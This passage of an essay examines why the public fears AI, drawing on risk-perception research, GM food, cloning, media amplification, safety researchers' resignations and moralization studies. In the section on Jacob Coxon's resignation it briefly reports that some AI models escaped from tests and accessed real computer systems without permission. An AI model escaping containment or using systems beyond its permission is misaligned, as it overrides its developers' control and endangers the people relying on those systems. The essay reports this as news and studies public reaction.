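People may also become calmer about a technology merely because it has been around for a long time. Inbar, Phelps and Rozin (2020) tested this in *Recency negativity* by giving Americans descriptions of food crops that farmers had either just begun to grow or had grown for many years. Participants judged the newer crops less favourably, whether the crops were produced by conventional breeding, irradiation or genetic engineering.

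In one study summarised in Dinerstein's *Is There Bias in How We Judge GMOs?*, newness counted against conventionally bred crops as much as against crops that scientists had altered with radiation. In the last study, participants judged maize that scientists had irradiated recently, 25 years ago or 100 years ago. Most of the suspicion was gone at 25 years, and the next 75 years made less difference.

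This is better evidence about novelty than the hazard ratings in the psychometric studies, because Inbar and colleagues could change a crop's age and keep the rest of the description the same. In the psychometric studies, newer hazards also differ from older ones in many other ways. People have had more time to notice any harm from an old crop, so preferring it is not necessarily irrational.

Genetically modified food shows the limits of this effect. Americans have eaten it for about 30 years, yet many still doubt that it is safe. One likely reason is that they rarely know when they are eating it, whereas participants in the experiments read how old each crop was. Another is that they may see no benefit from it. Maize engineered to resist insects, for example, helps farmers, but people who eat it notice no difference.

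People usually know when they are using a chatbot and can see what they get from it, so AI should have an advantage over GM food. But chatbots have been popular only since late 2022. If a technology needs something like 25 years to stop seeming new, it is far too early to expect that of AI. Developers also keep releasing systems that can do new things, so people may never feel they are dealing with the same technology for long.

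### AI use and concern about AI

Use of AI and concern about it have both grown, which is hard to reconcile with this view. Concern jumped just as many people were trying chatbots for the first time. Roser notes that Quinnipiac subtitled its March 2026 poll "Americans' AI use increases while views on it sour". YouGov published a September poll under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

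Quinnipiac's figures also show that many users are worried. In March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 27% had never used it. Even if every non-user expected more harm, the remaining 28% of Americans who did would be users, so at least 38% of users expected more harm. The true figure is probably higher, because some non-users must be optimistic about AI.

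Still, a national trend cannot rule out that using AI calms people. News about AI was changing at the same time, and it could have raised concern among everyone while use lowered it among users. Suppose that using AI makes people 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned. That figure and the others in this example are invented, except for the totals, which match Pew's.

| | Before | After |
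|---|---|---|
| Share of people who use AI | 20% | 70% |
| Concerned, among non-users | 40% | 59% |
| Concerned, among users | 30% | 49% |
| Concerned, among everyone | 38% | 52% |

In this example, overall concern rises by 14 points, even though every new user is calmer than they would have been without using AI. If AI use had not spread, concern would have risen by 19 points.

Data on individuals are more useful. In *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare*, Westerbeek, de León and van Weert (2026) analysed a survey of 3,915 Dutch adults from a randomly recruited panel. On a 1 to 7 scale of agreement, respondents agreed more that increased automated decision-making in healthcare would be risky (4.8 on average) than that it would be helpful (3.5) or fairer (3.1). The researchers then estimated how these views varied with experience of AI, controlling for age, sex, education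 and several other factors.

People who were more familiar with AI thought automated decisions would be more helpful and fairer, but also riskier. Someone whose familiarity was one standard deviation above average would score about 0.3 points higher on helpfulness and 0.1 points higher on risk. Both differences are small, but the affect heuristic doesn't easily explain the combination. If people judged risk and benefit from a single feeling, those who saw more benefit should have seen less risk. People who know more about AI may judge the two more separately, as the Australian students did when they had time to think.

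By contrast, people who more often asked chatbots about their health thought automated decisions slightly more helpful and fairer, and less risky, which fits the view that use calms people. "Familiarity" in this study mostly meant awareness, since respondents rated how familiar they were with five things, including algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Knowing what a deepfake is could easily make someone more worried about AI. The results therefore suggest that hearing about AI and using it have different effects, which would explain how concern can rise with awareness even if use is reassuring.

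The main weakness is that respondents answered the survey only once. Using chatbots for health questions may have made people less worried, or people who were already less worried may have been more willing to use them. Very few respondents used chatbots this way at all. The average was 1.3 on a scale where 1 meant never, so the result depends on a small and probably unusual group.

People who were confident that physicians could tell AI-written content from human writing expected automated decisions to be fairer and more helpful. Westerbeek and colleagues suggest that people are reassured when a competent human supervises the system. If so, the benefits of AI may calm patients only when they also trust the people in charge of it.

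### Why AI may not follow IVF

The people who accept the risks of IVF are largely the people who want its benefits. A couple who distrust it can refuse it, and their neighbours' treatment does them no harm. People who refuse AI can still be harmed by others' use of it. Marion, the invented hospital accountant, saves an hour a day with a chatbot, but she could lose her job to AI whether or not she uses it. She can be entirely comfortable with the chatbot and still worry about what companies and governments will do with the technology.

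Using a chatbot also gives people little evidence about the more serious dangers. Years of harmless use may reasonably convince someone that a chatbot is safe for drafting emails, but not that a system far more capable than humans would be safe. Regular use might even increase worry, because someone who has watched a chatbot do a morning's work in a minute may find predictions about mass unemployment or superhuman AI easier to believe.

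Everyday use is therefore most likely to reduce a person's concern about the product they use. It could leave their concern about AI in general unchanged, or increase it. This would explain how AI can be both popular and alarming, but it also means cloning's lack of users can explain only part of the difference in alarm about the two technologies.

### Following the same people over time

To separate the effect of use from people's earlier attitudes, researchers could survey the same people before and after some of them started using AI. They would then subtract the change in concern among people who still did not use it from the change among new users. If concern rose by 4 points among new users and by 10 points among the others, the estimated effect of use would be −6 points. The Dutch survey is the first of six planned rounds with the same panel, so it may eventually allow this comparison.

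Even that could mislead if something else changed for the new users at the same time. An employer might introduce AI and cut jobs in the same month, which would make using AI seem more alarming than it is. An experiment would be better. Researchers could recruit people who don't use AI and offer a random half of them free access and some training. Suppose that after six months 46% of those who received the offer were concerned about AI, compared with 52% of the rest. If 60% of the first group had taken up the offer and nobody in the second had started using AI, the 6-point difference would mean that concern fell by 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points, among those who took it up.

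The experiment would need separate questions about the product, AI's effect on jobs and society, and systems more capable than humans. A fall in concern on all three would strongly support the view that use calms people. If only concern about the product fell, wider use would do little to reduce public alarm about AI. Researchers would also have to start soon, because fewer people remain who have not tried AI, and those people may be unusually hard to reassure.

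## The view that media, experts and organised groups turn alarm up or down

Few people have seen a cloned animal, tested a GM crop or watched an AI system misbehave in a laboratory. Most people hear about such things from journalists, scientists, campaigners, politicians and friends, who pass on only some of what they know. On this view, the same danger causes alarm when these people repeat and dramatise warnings about it, and little alarm when they ignore the warnings or play them down.

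This view would explain how alarm can jump within months when the technology has hardly changed. It fits GM food in Britain well and the surges of attention to AI fairly well, but it fits human cloning badly.

### From an event to a public response

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why accidents that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous social effects. In social amplification, media, experts, groups and institutions strengthen or weaken public concern about a hazard. One of the paper's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, which probably killed nobody.

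| Step | What happens | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An accident, leak or discovery reveals a risk | The reactor releases radioactive material |
| Signal | People learn of the event and what it seems to imply | Journalists report that a hydrogen bubble could explode within two days |
| Passing on | Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends select, interpret and repeat the information | The sheer quantity of coverage shapes what people think is at stake |
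| Public response | People decide how serious the risk is and whether to accept it | Opposition to nuclear power grows |
| Secondary effects | The consequences reach other people, companies and technologies | Regulators tighten the rules, reactors worldwide run less, and the plant's owner suffers huge losses |

Kasperson and colleagues call the people and organisations that pass on information "amplification stations" and compare the system to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and filters out others. A station can change a message when interpreting it and again when rewording it for the next audience.

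Amplification is thought to depend on the amount of information, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its wording brings to mind (calling a waste site a "dump", for example). Heavy coverage may increase fear even when it is accurate and balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones.

A signal event is one that people read as a warning of worse to come, so its social effects exceed its direct harm. A train crash that kills many people may not be a signal event, because everybody understands trains. The 1988 paper also lists a regulator or company official resigning on grounds of conscience as a likely signal event, since people may conclude that managers are hiding the risks.

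The secondary effects of alarm can lead to further effects. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are the riskiest phases of operation. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French cheesemakers were at first pleased by their rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than a quarter.

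### How concern fades

The same process can weaken concern. Kasperson and colleagues cite smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. All three are serious, well-documented hazards, but the public took little interest in them in the 1980s. Some weakening is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every risk they meet in a day, but it can also leave people unprotected.

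Small differences in how people pass on a warning could have large effects. If ten people pass it on in turn and each makes it 10% more alarming, it ends up about 2.6 times as alarming as it began (1.1¹⁰). If each makes it 10% less alarming, it ends up about a third as alarming (0.9¹⁰). These numbers are invented, and real warnings travel by many routes at once, but similar compounding could make the outcome hard to predict.

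Until recently, the risk of human extinction from AI may have been a case of weakened concern. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and only about 2% thought it likely and did name AI. Dread alone can't explain the low ranking, because these people already accepted that extinction might happen. Perhaps the news, their party and their friends all treated it as something that could wait. They may also have thought that nothing could be done, or have answered without much thought.

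### The scientists' letter of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

The first public alarm about genetic engineering came from the scientists doing it. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

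Experts send a strong signal when they ask for a halt to their own work, and the request had wider effects. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings on a planned Harvard laboratory and asked for a pause in the riskier experiments. After studying the matter for several months, a board of local residents recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

The controversy then faded. No accident happened, many scientists decided that they had overestimated the danger, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. But on the map of hazards that Slovic published in 1987, DNA technology was still high on both dread and the unknown. People's unease seems to have survived after those who had raised the warning stopped repeating it.

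### The weeks after Dolly

The *Observer*, a British newspaper, broke the news of Dolly the sheep's birth on 23 February 1997, when she was seven months old. Her birth had harmed nobody, and no scientist was known to be trying to clone a person, but the reaction was immediate. President Bill Clinton asked the national bioethics commission to report within 90 days, and the Vatican's newspaper called for a ban on human cloning. On 4 March Clinton barred federal funding for it. The commission heard from Catholic, Protestant, Jewish and Muslim scholars the same month.

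An unusually large share of the people who told the public about human cloning opposed it. Most disputed technologies are defended by someone with a commercial interest in them, but even Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, told American senators that there was no acceptable reason to clone a person. People who knew nothing about cloning learned of it and heard it condemned at almost the same time.

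In a poll for CNN and *Time* taken within a week of the news about Dolly, 89% of Americans called human cloning morally unacceptable, and 74% thought it was against God's will. Journalists and leaders had had little time to persuade people, so many probably objected already. In late 1993, after American researchers had split human embryos to make twins, about three-quarters of respondents to another CNN/*Time* poll said that human cloning was not a good thing. The wording was different, so the two figures don't show how much opposition grew, but most of it evidently existed before Dolly. Media coverage therefore explains the sudden public attention to cloning better than it explains the opposition.

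### GM food in Britain

GM food in Europe fits the framework best. In February 1996 British supermarkets began selling clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, and it sold well. The next month the government announced that "mad cow disease" had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn GM soya arrived from the United States mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could no longer tell which foods contained GM ingredients.

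In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly. The institute suspended him, and in February 1999 a group of scientists publicly defended him. Newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food", activists tore up trial crops, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. By May 2000 the UK Parliament's science office had published a report by Durant and Lindsey (2000) that used a quantitative analysis of press coverage.

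Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The Media and Genetically Modified Foods*, compared attitudes before, during and after the surge of coverage in spring 1999. People saw more risk in GM food as reporting increased and less as it declined, as the framework predicts. The fall in perceived risk is stronger evidence than the rise, because a steady trend towards distrust could explain the rise but not the fall. The study had no comparison group that missed the coverage, so other events in those months could have contributed.

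Two other results fit the theory less well. People came to see less benefit in GM food during the coverage, and this change appeared to be permanent. If they judged risk and benefit from a single feeling, as the affect heuristic holds, their view of the benefits should have recovered when their fear subsided. The framework also includes lost trust among its secondary effects, yet trust in the regulators did not change, perhaps because the beef scandal had already lowered it.

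Scientists can also increase alarm without intending to. *GM food* (Gilland, 2002), an article on the opinion website spiked, discusses a 2002 report by the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy. The report noted the lack of evidence that GM crops had harmed anyone, but one newspaper's headline was "Fears for babies from GM milk". Gilland partly blames the academy for giving prominence to hypothetical dangers, and argues that it did so to improve its public standing. That motive is hard to prove, but a newspaper looking for a story would naturally pick the hypothetical danger.

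The United States is a difficult case for the framework. Americans were eating the same crops, and their newspapers also carried warnings, including reports of a 1999 study suggesting that GM maize pollen could kill monarch butterflies. Yet American shoppers and supermarkets did not revolt on the British scale. A defender of the framework could reasonably reply that Americans had not just been through a beef scandal, but that explanation is easy to find once the outcome is known.

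### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI. Late that month, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

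Concern in Pew's surveys jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, and that timing fits the framework. But ChatGPT's rise in popularity, stories about cheating and lost jobs, and the warnings about extinction all came in the same eight months, and two surveys can't separate their effects.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes AI at the time of Hinton's departure as mostly "a story of astonishment", with no public backlash for a warning to build on. Pew's figures suggest that people were also already worried, although their worry had little political effect.

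Concern about AI was no higher in June 2026 than three years earlier, although more researchers had resigned and warned the public in that time. In Britain, people saw less risk in GM food once media coverage of it died down. Concern about AI may have lasted because AI stayed in the news, but on this view it is odd that further warnings did not raise it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Events in the summer of 2026 had prepared people for bad news about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from tests and accessed real computer systems without permission, PBS reported. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways to deliberately pace AI development.

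In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI on the social network X of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years doing research at the two companies. Lichtenberg compares the response with the response to two earlier resignations over safety. The figure for Coxon comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

| Who resigned | Date | Views of the post on X |
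|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 115 million within days |

Coxon's post had about 19 times as many views as Leike's, although their messages were similar and Leike was the more senior researcher. The figures count how often X displayed each post, not how many people read it, and they cover different lengths of time, but a difference this large can't be due only to how the views were counted.

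Coxon's case stood out partly because people who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Politicians also responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

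Lichtenberg puts more weight on the growing opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. People angry about their power bills had a new reason to share frightening posts about the companies responsible.

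The other explanation is an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more. A cascade can begin almost by chance, for example when a few popular accounts happen to share a post early. Later warnings should also spread widely if data centres had already made people receptive to them, but many similar posts will go unnoticed if luck was decisive.

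Attention surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The effect on opinion is less clear. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans were no more likely in September than in March to expect AI to do more harm than good. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports rising worry in Britain after the same warnings. Trust had started to fall before the post. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust over AI fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026.

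Liberals and conservatives also reacted differently over the longer run. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents and warnings, but only liberals became more worried. The framework can explain this, since people interpret news with the help of friends and political leaders. It is harder to explain why conservatives' concern barely changed when a senator as prominent as Cruz was warning about AI, though he may have spoken too late to affect the figures.

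Coxon's resignation may also have had secondary effects. By late November the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* had carried headlines about six AI companies signing an accord with the White House and about lawsuits over loss of control. The resignation can't be credited with all of this, because models had escaped and opposition to data centres had grown before Coxon posted anything.

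### When the people selling a technology warn about it

Companies normally reassure the public about their products. Monsanto, the American company behind the GM soya, ran newspaper advertisements in Britain in 1998 to promote GM food. AI companies market their products widely, but have also warned that the technology could kill everyone.

AI companies' warnings about their own products could raise or lower public concern. A warning is more believable when the speaker loses by giving it, so people would pay attention if an oil company warned about its own oil. Kasperson and colleagues note that audiences discount an industry's statements when they doubt its impartiality. But a company that warns that AI may be too powerful to control is also telling investors and customers that AI is very powerful. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this point,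 and the conservative blog Hot Air ran a piece by Welborn (2026) whose headline, *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, treats the alarm as organised. People who see the warnings as marketing have a reason to ignore them.

Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, also report a suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that would suit them as the dominant companies. They reject the charge of hype because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over months of conversations. But a company's employees can be sincere while its executives have a commercial motive. The charge is especially weak against Coxon, who told Axios that he had left two months before any of his company shares would have vested.

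Distrust of AI companies has not led most people to dismiss the danger. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since these figures total 147%, at least 47% of Americans must hold both views. Some may distrust the leaders because they warn that their products might kill people but keep building them.

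Gardels (2026) wrote *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* in response to a call for slower progress in AI from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea in principle, as did Elon Musk. The title's claim is plausible, but the polls can't confirm it because these statements came within days of Coxon's post. An experiment could test this better by giving people the same warning from a chief executive, a former employee who gave up shares, or a university scientist, and comparing how worried they became.

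The mixed message from AI executives probably weakened the warnings about AI before 2026. After Dolly, scientists spoke against human cloning, and no reputable scientist tried it. In 1974, Berg's group asked for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments, and scientists stopped them. The executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement went on to release better models, and most people would reasonably infer from this that the danger was not urgent.

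### Does the framework predict anything?

It is hard to use this view to predict whether the public will become alarmed. After a surge of alarm, one can always find newspapers that exaggerated, experts who disagreed and groups that campaigned, and it is just as easy to find someone who played the danger down when no alarm follows. Kasperson and colleagues admitted in 1988 that they did not yet have a full theory, and they left open whether one would be able to predict public reactions. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called their approach a conceptual framework.

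HSE (2001), a British government report on risk and the media, concluded that the framework raises useful research questions but does not give a coherent and full account of how the media affect people. It also found that journalists respond to public concerns as well as shaping them, and that the public are "sophisticated users of the media". British editors may have printed frightening stories about GM food because their readers were already uneasy. In that case, coverage and fear would rise together even if the coverage did little to increase the fear.

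It's also unclear what amplification increases. An essay from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the question of whether it makes a risk "louder or riskier". The 1988 paper leaves this unclear because it tries to explain strong reactions to risks that experts consider minor, but also denies that there is any "true" risk for the public to distort. Experts on AI disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, so nobody can say whether the public has exaggerated or underestimated the danger.

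Defenders can answer that a framework is a guide to what researchers should measure, and that some parts of this one have passed tests. Frewer and colleagues explain that such tests are rare partly because researchers seldom know when amplification is about to happen, so they have no survey from before it. When they did have one, perceived risk moved as expected. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it conveyed grew as it was retold. This is good evidence that amplification happens, but it does not help much with predicting which warning will set it off.

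The resignations from AI companies illustrate the problem. The framework deserves credit for including resignations on grounds of conscience in its list of likely signal events decades before Coxon's. But Leike and Sharma also resigned over safety, and no one could have predicted from the list that Coxon would get a hundred times more views than Sharma.

Human cloning fits this view worst. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed, without evidence, to have produced the first cloned baby, and the claim received worldwide coverage. Gallup's figure for moral condemnation of cloning barely changed the following May. It was already too high to rise much, but it could have fallen a long way as cloning dropped out of the news, and it didn't. A defender could reply that lasting attitudes are among the secondary effects listed in 1988. But if fear that fades with the coverage and condemnation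 that outlasts it by decades both support the framework, no poll result on cloning could count against it.

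## Whether opposition to AI has become moral too

Moralization turns a preference or a practical worry into a matter of right and wrong. If people have moralized AI, as most Americans seem to have moralized human cloning, evidence that AI is safe should change far fewer minds. People who oppose AI on moral grounds may also be harder to outvote or ignore. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites research that links moral convictions with intolerance of opposing views, resistance to majority opinion and political engagement.

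Some opposition to AI appears to be moral. But it comes from a minority of Americans, and the best evidence for it concerns uses such as AI art and AI companions, not the risk of catastrophe.

### The moralization study

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies. One of the colleagues, Yoel Inbar, also worked on the disputed surveys on GM food.

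The first study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. AI was moralized at a level comparable to GM organisms and vaccines, though it ranked above both. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Headlines show how journalists write, which may differ from what readers think. A headline accusing an AI company of cheating artists would contain moral language, but cheating is wrong with any technology. The comparison with GM organisms may also overstate how moralized AI is, because the fiercest arguments about GM food were long over by 2018. The comparison with vaccines doesn't have this problem, since they were at the centre of a bitter dispute during the pandemic.

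The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% were opposed. Most opponents objected regardless of the risks and benefits, as in the surveys on GM food. Most also said that doing a little of it is as wrong as doing a lot and that it would be wrong everywhere, two answers typical of moral objections. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* covered four uses, and most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal AI, but apparently not for chatbots.

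Consequence-insensitive opponents of AI, who would oppose a use whatever its consequences, are a minority. 44% of Americans opposed the least popular use, so if most of them were consequence-insensitive, these opponents made up between 22% and 44% of Americans. For the most popular use, they made up at most 6%. By comparison, 46% of respondents in the first American survey on GM food were consequence-insensitive opponents, and 86% of Americans call human cloning morally wrong.

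Michael Inzlicht, another member of the team, likewise called the people who moralize AI "a minority despite how loud they are" in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). That description fits the data better than the broader claim Inzlicht had made two months earlier, when introducing *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), that attitudes to AI had shifted from preferences to something "good-versus-evil".

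### One moral attitude or several?

The team also tested whether people object to each use of AI separately. They used structural equation modelling, which checks how well one or more proposed underlying attitudes can reproduce the correlations between people's answers. A model with a single attitude fitted best. For example, people who moralized AI art also tended to moralize AI companions. Opponents usually gave practical reasons, but the team concluded that a general moral feeling about AI comes first and that people find reasons for it afterwards.

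The feeling may well come before the practical reasons for some people, but these correlations can't establish that. People who distrust AI companies, or who tend to agree with any strongly worded statement, would also object to many uses at once. The practical reasons may also be sincere, as they seem to be for many opponents of GM food.

The final study is the most persuasive because it measured behaviour. The team invited participants from two of the surveys back, after 75 days for one and 573 days for the other, to do a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. If that effect compounds, someone one standard deviation above average would use AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below it (0.58² ≈ 0.34).

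Participants answered the survey long before the task, so they can't have adjusted their moral views to excuse what they did in it. Those who refused AI also gave something up, which makes it harder to dismiss their answers as careless. But people who moralize AI have probably had less practice with it and may trust it less to grade accurately. Either could account for part of the 42%.

### Would proof of safety make these uses acceptable?

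*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered far more uses, 100 in all. Each of 589 Americans recruited from an online panel judged 12 of them. Participants ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. They then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01. The table shows five of the least acceptable uses.

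| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to launch nuclear bombs | 1.31 | 94% | 62% | 64% |
| Sentencing criminals without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| Looking after children (robot) | 1.89 | 86% | 78% | 47% |
| Having a romantic relationship (robot) | 1.89 | 42% | 97% | 12% |
| Flying passenger planes with no pilot on board | 1.94 | 93% | 58% | 51% |

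Participants found a robot lover exactly as unacceptable as a robot nanny, but far fewer thought the lover was risky. Nearly all called the lover unnatural, which resembles the common objection to cloning.

Across all 100 uses, risk and benefit explained 69.6% of the differences in average acceptability. Adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised the figure to 91.4%. People therefore seem to object to some uses of AI for reasons other than risk and benefit.

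Both percentages are probably too high, because they come from averages and because participants may have rated a use to match the boxes they had just ticked. Eriksson and colleagues checked for the second problem by giving equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities still explained a large share of the differences, 46.6%.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how much proof of safety would help. For the 40 personal uses, the fitted equation is:

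acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability

Each quality's value is the share of participants who ticked it, from 0 to 1. The equation gives a romantic relationship with a robot a score of 1.9. If nobody thought it risky, the score would rise only to 2.3, well short of the neutral point of 4. In the corresponding equation for organisations' uses of AI, risk has a larger weight (−1.64). If nobody thought pilotless planes risky, their score would rise from 2.1 to 3.6, close to neutral.

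Proof of safety might increase acceptance more than this suggests, because the equations describe differences between uses, not what happens when a use becomes safer. Pilotless planes would probably seem less unnatural after years of safe flights. People with more experience of a use generally found it more acceptable and less unnatural, though they may have tried it because they already approved of it.

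The enormous variation between uses in the table is compatible with a single moral attitude to AI, because that attitude concerns how people differ from each other. Two people can rank all 100 uses in the same order while one of them rates every use a point lower. A person's attitude and the particular use both matter, since even people who strongly dislike AI probably mind a scheduling tool less than a robot judge.

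### Machines that decide to kill

Autonomous weapons are a likely target of moral opposition to AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in early 2026. They measured principled opposition with three statements, including one that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They also asked how appropriate respondents found six military uses of AI. The table gives average answers in five of the countries, on scales from 1 to 7.

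| Country | Machines should never decide about life and death | Appropriate: analysing satellite images | Appropriate: destroying enemy units with no human involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.05 | 5.22 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.08 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.33 | 4.15 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.30 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.40 | 5.06 |

People strongly agreed that machines should never make such decisions, but then gave a middling score to a system that makes them. This was the least popular of the six uses everywhere, but its average score fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

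The two answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the question described a defence system and "enemy units" might mean drones or empty vehicles. More people also declined to judge the weapon than declined to judge the principle. Even so, many respondents must have endorsed an absolute rule and then made an exception to it. Royzman's team found something similar when they questioned apparent absolutists about GM food more closely. People who oppose AI art and AI companions regardless of the consequences might also make exceptions if researchers pressed them.

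The principle also had little influence on people's views of other military AI. Stronger principled opposition was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17) but made almost no difference to average support across all six uses (−0.02). Believing that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with support in both cases (0.74 and 0.63). People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to military AI, perhaps because they expected rival countries to have it.

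This is hard to reconcile with the idea that one moral attitude lies behind most objections to AI. The two results can both be right, because Jungherr and colleagues measured a specific principle, not a general feeling. But a campaign against killer robots evidently can't be relied on to turn people against AI as a whole.

### How the moral concerns differ from those about cloning

People who object to AI on moral grounds seem to have at least four concerns, none of them mainly about how human beings come into existence.

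Authenticity is the idea that some work ought to be a person's own. *A Costly Co-Pilot?* describes four studies with 1,219 people in three countries. Participants judged people who used AI for a task to have worse moral character than people who did it unaided, apparently because they seemed to have made less effort. This objection would still apply if the AI were accurate and harmless, and it might be stronger for a more capable AI, which would leave the user even less to do.

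Another concern is dignity. Dang and Liu (2026), in *Dehumanization risks associated with artificial intelligence use*, review research on how AI can lead people to feel treated as objects, or to see themselves and others as less than fully human. Critics of cloning also appeal to dignity, but usually that of the cloned child, whereas with AI it is the dignity of the patient, worker or customer who deals with the machine.

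Many people also want humans to keep certain roles. Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 10,000 people in 20 countries how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists (*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, 2024). AI judges were the most or second most feared in every country. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China.

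Dong and colleagues expected people to fear AI in jobs that need human qualities they doubt it can have. Participants rated how far each job requires eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how far AI could ever show them. Each requirement that participants thought AI could meet was associated with about one point less fear on a 100-point scale. This tiny effect explained only 0.4% of the differences between individual answers, but the match between a job's requirements and AI's perceived potential explained 40% of the differences between average fears for each job in each country.

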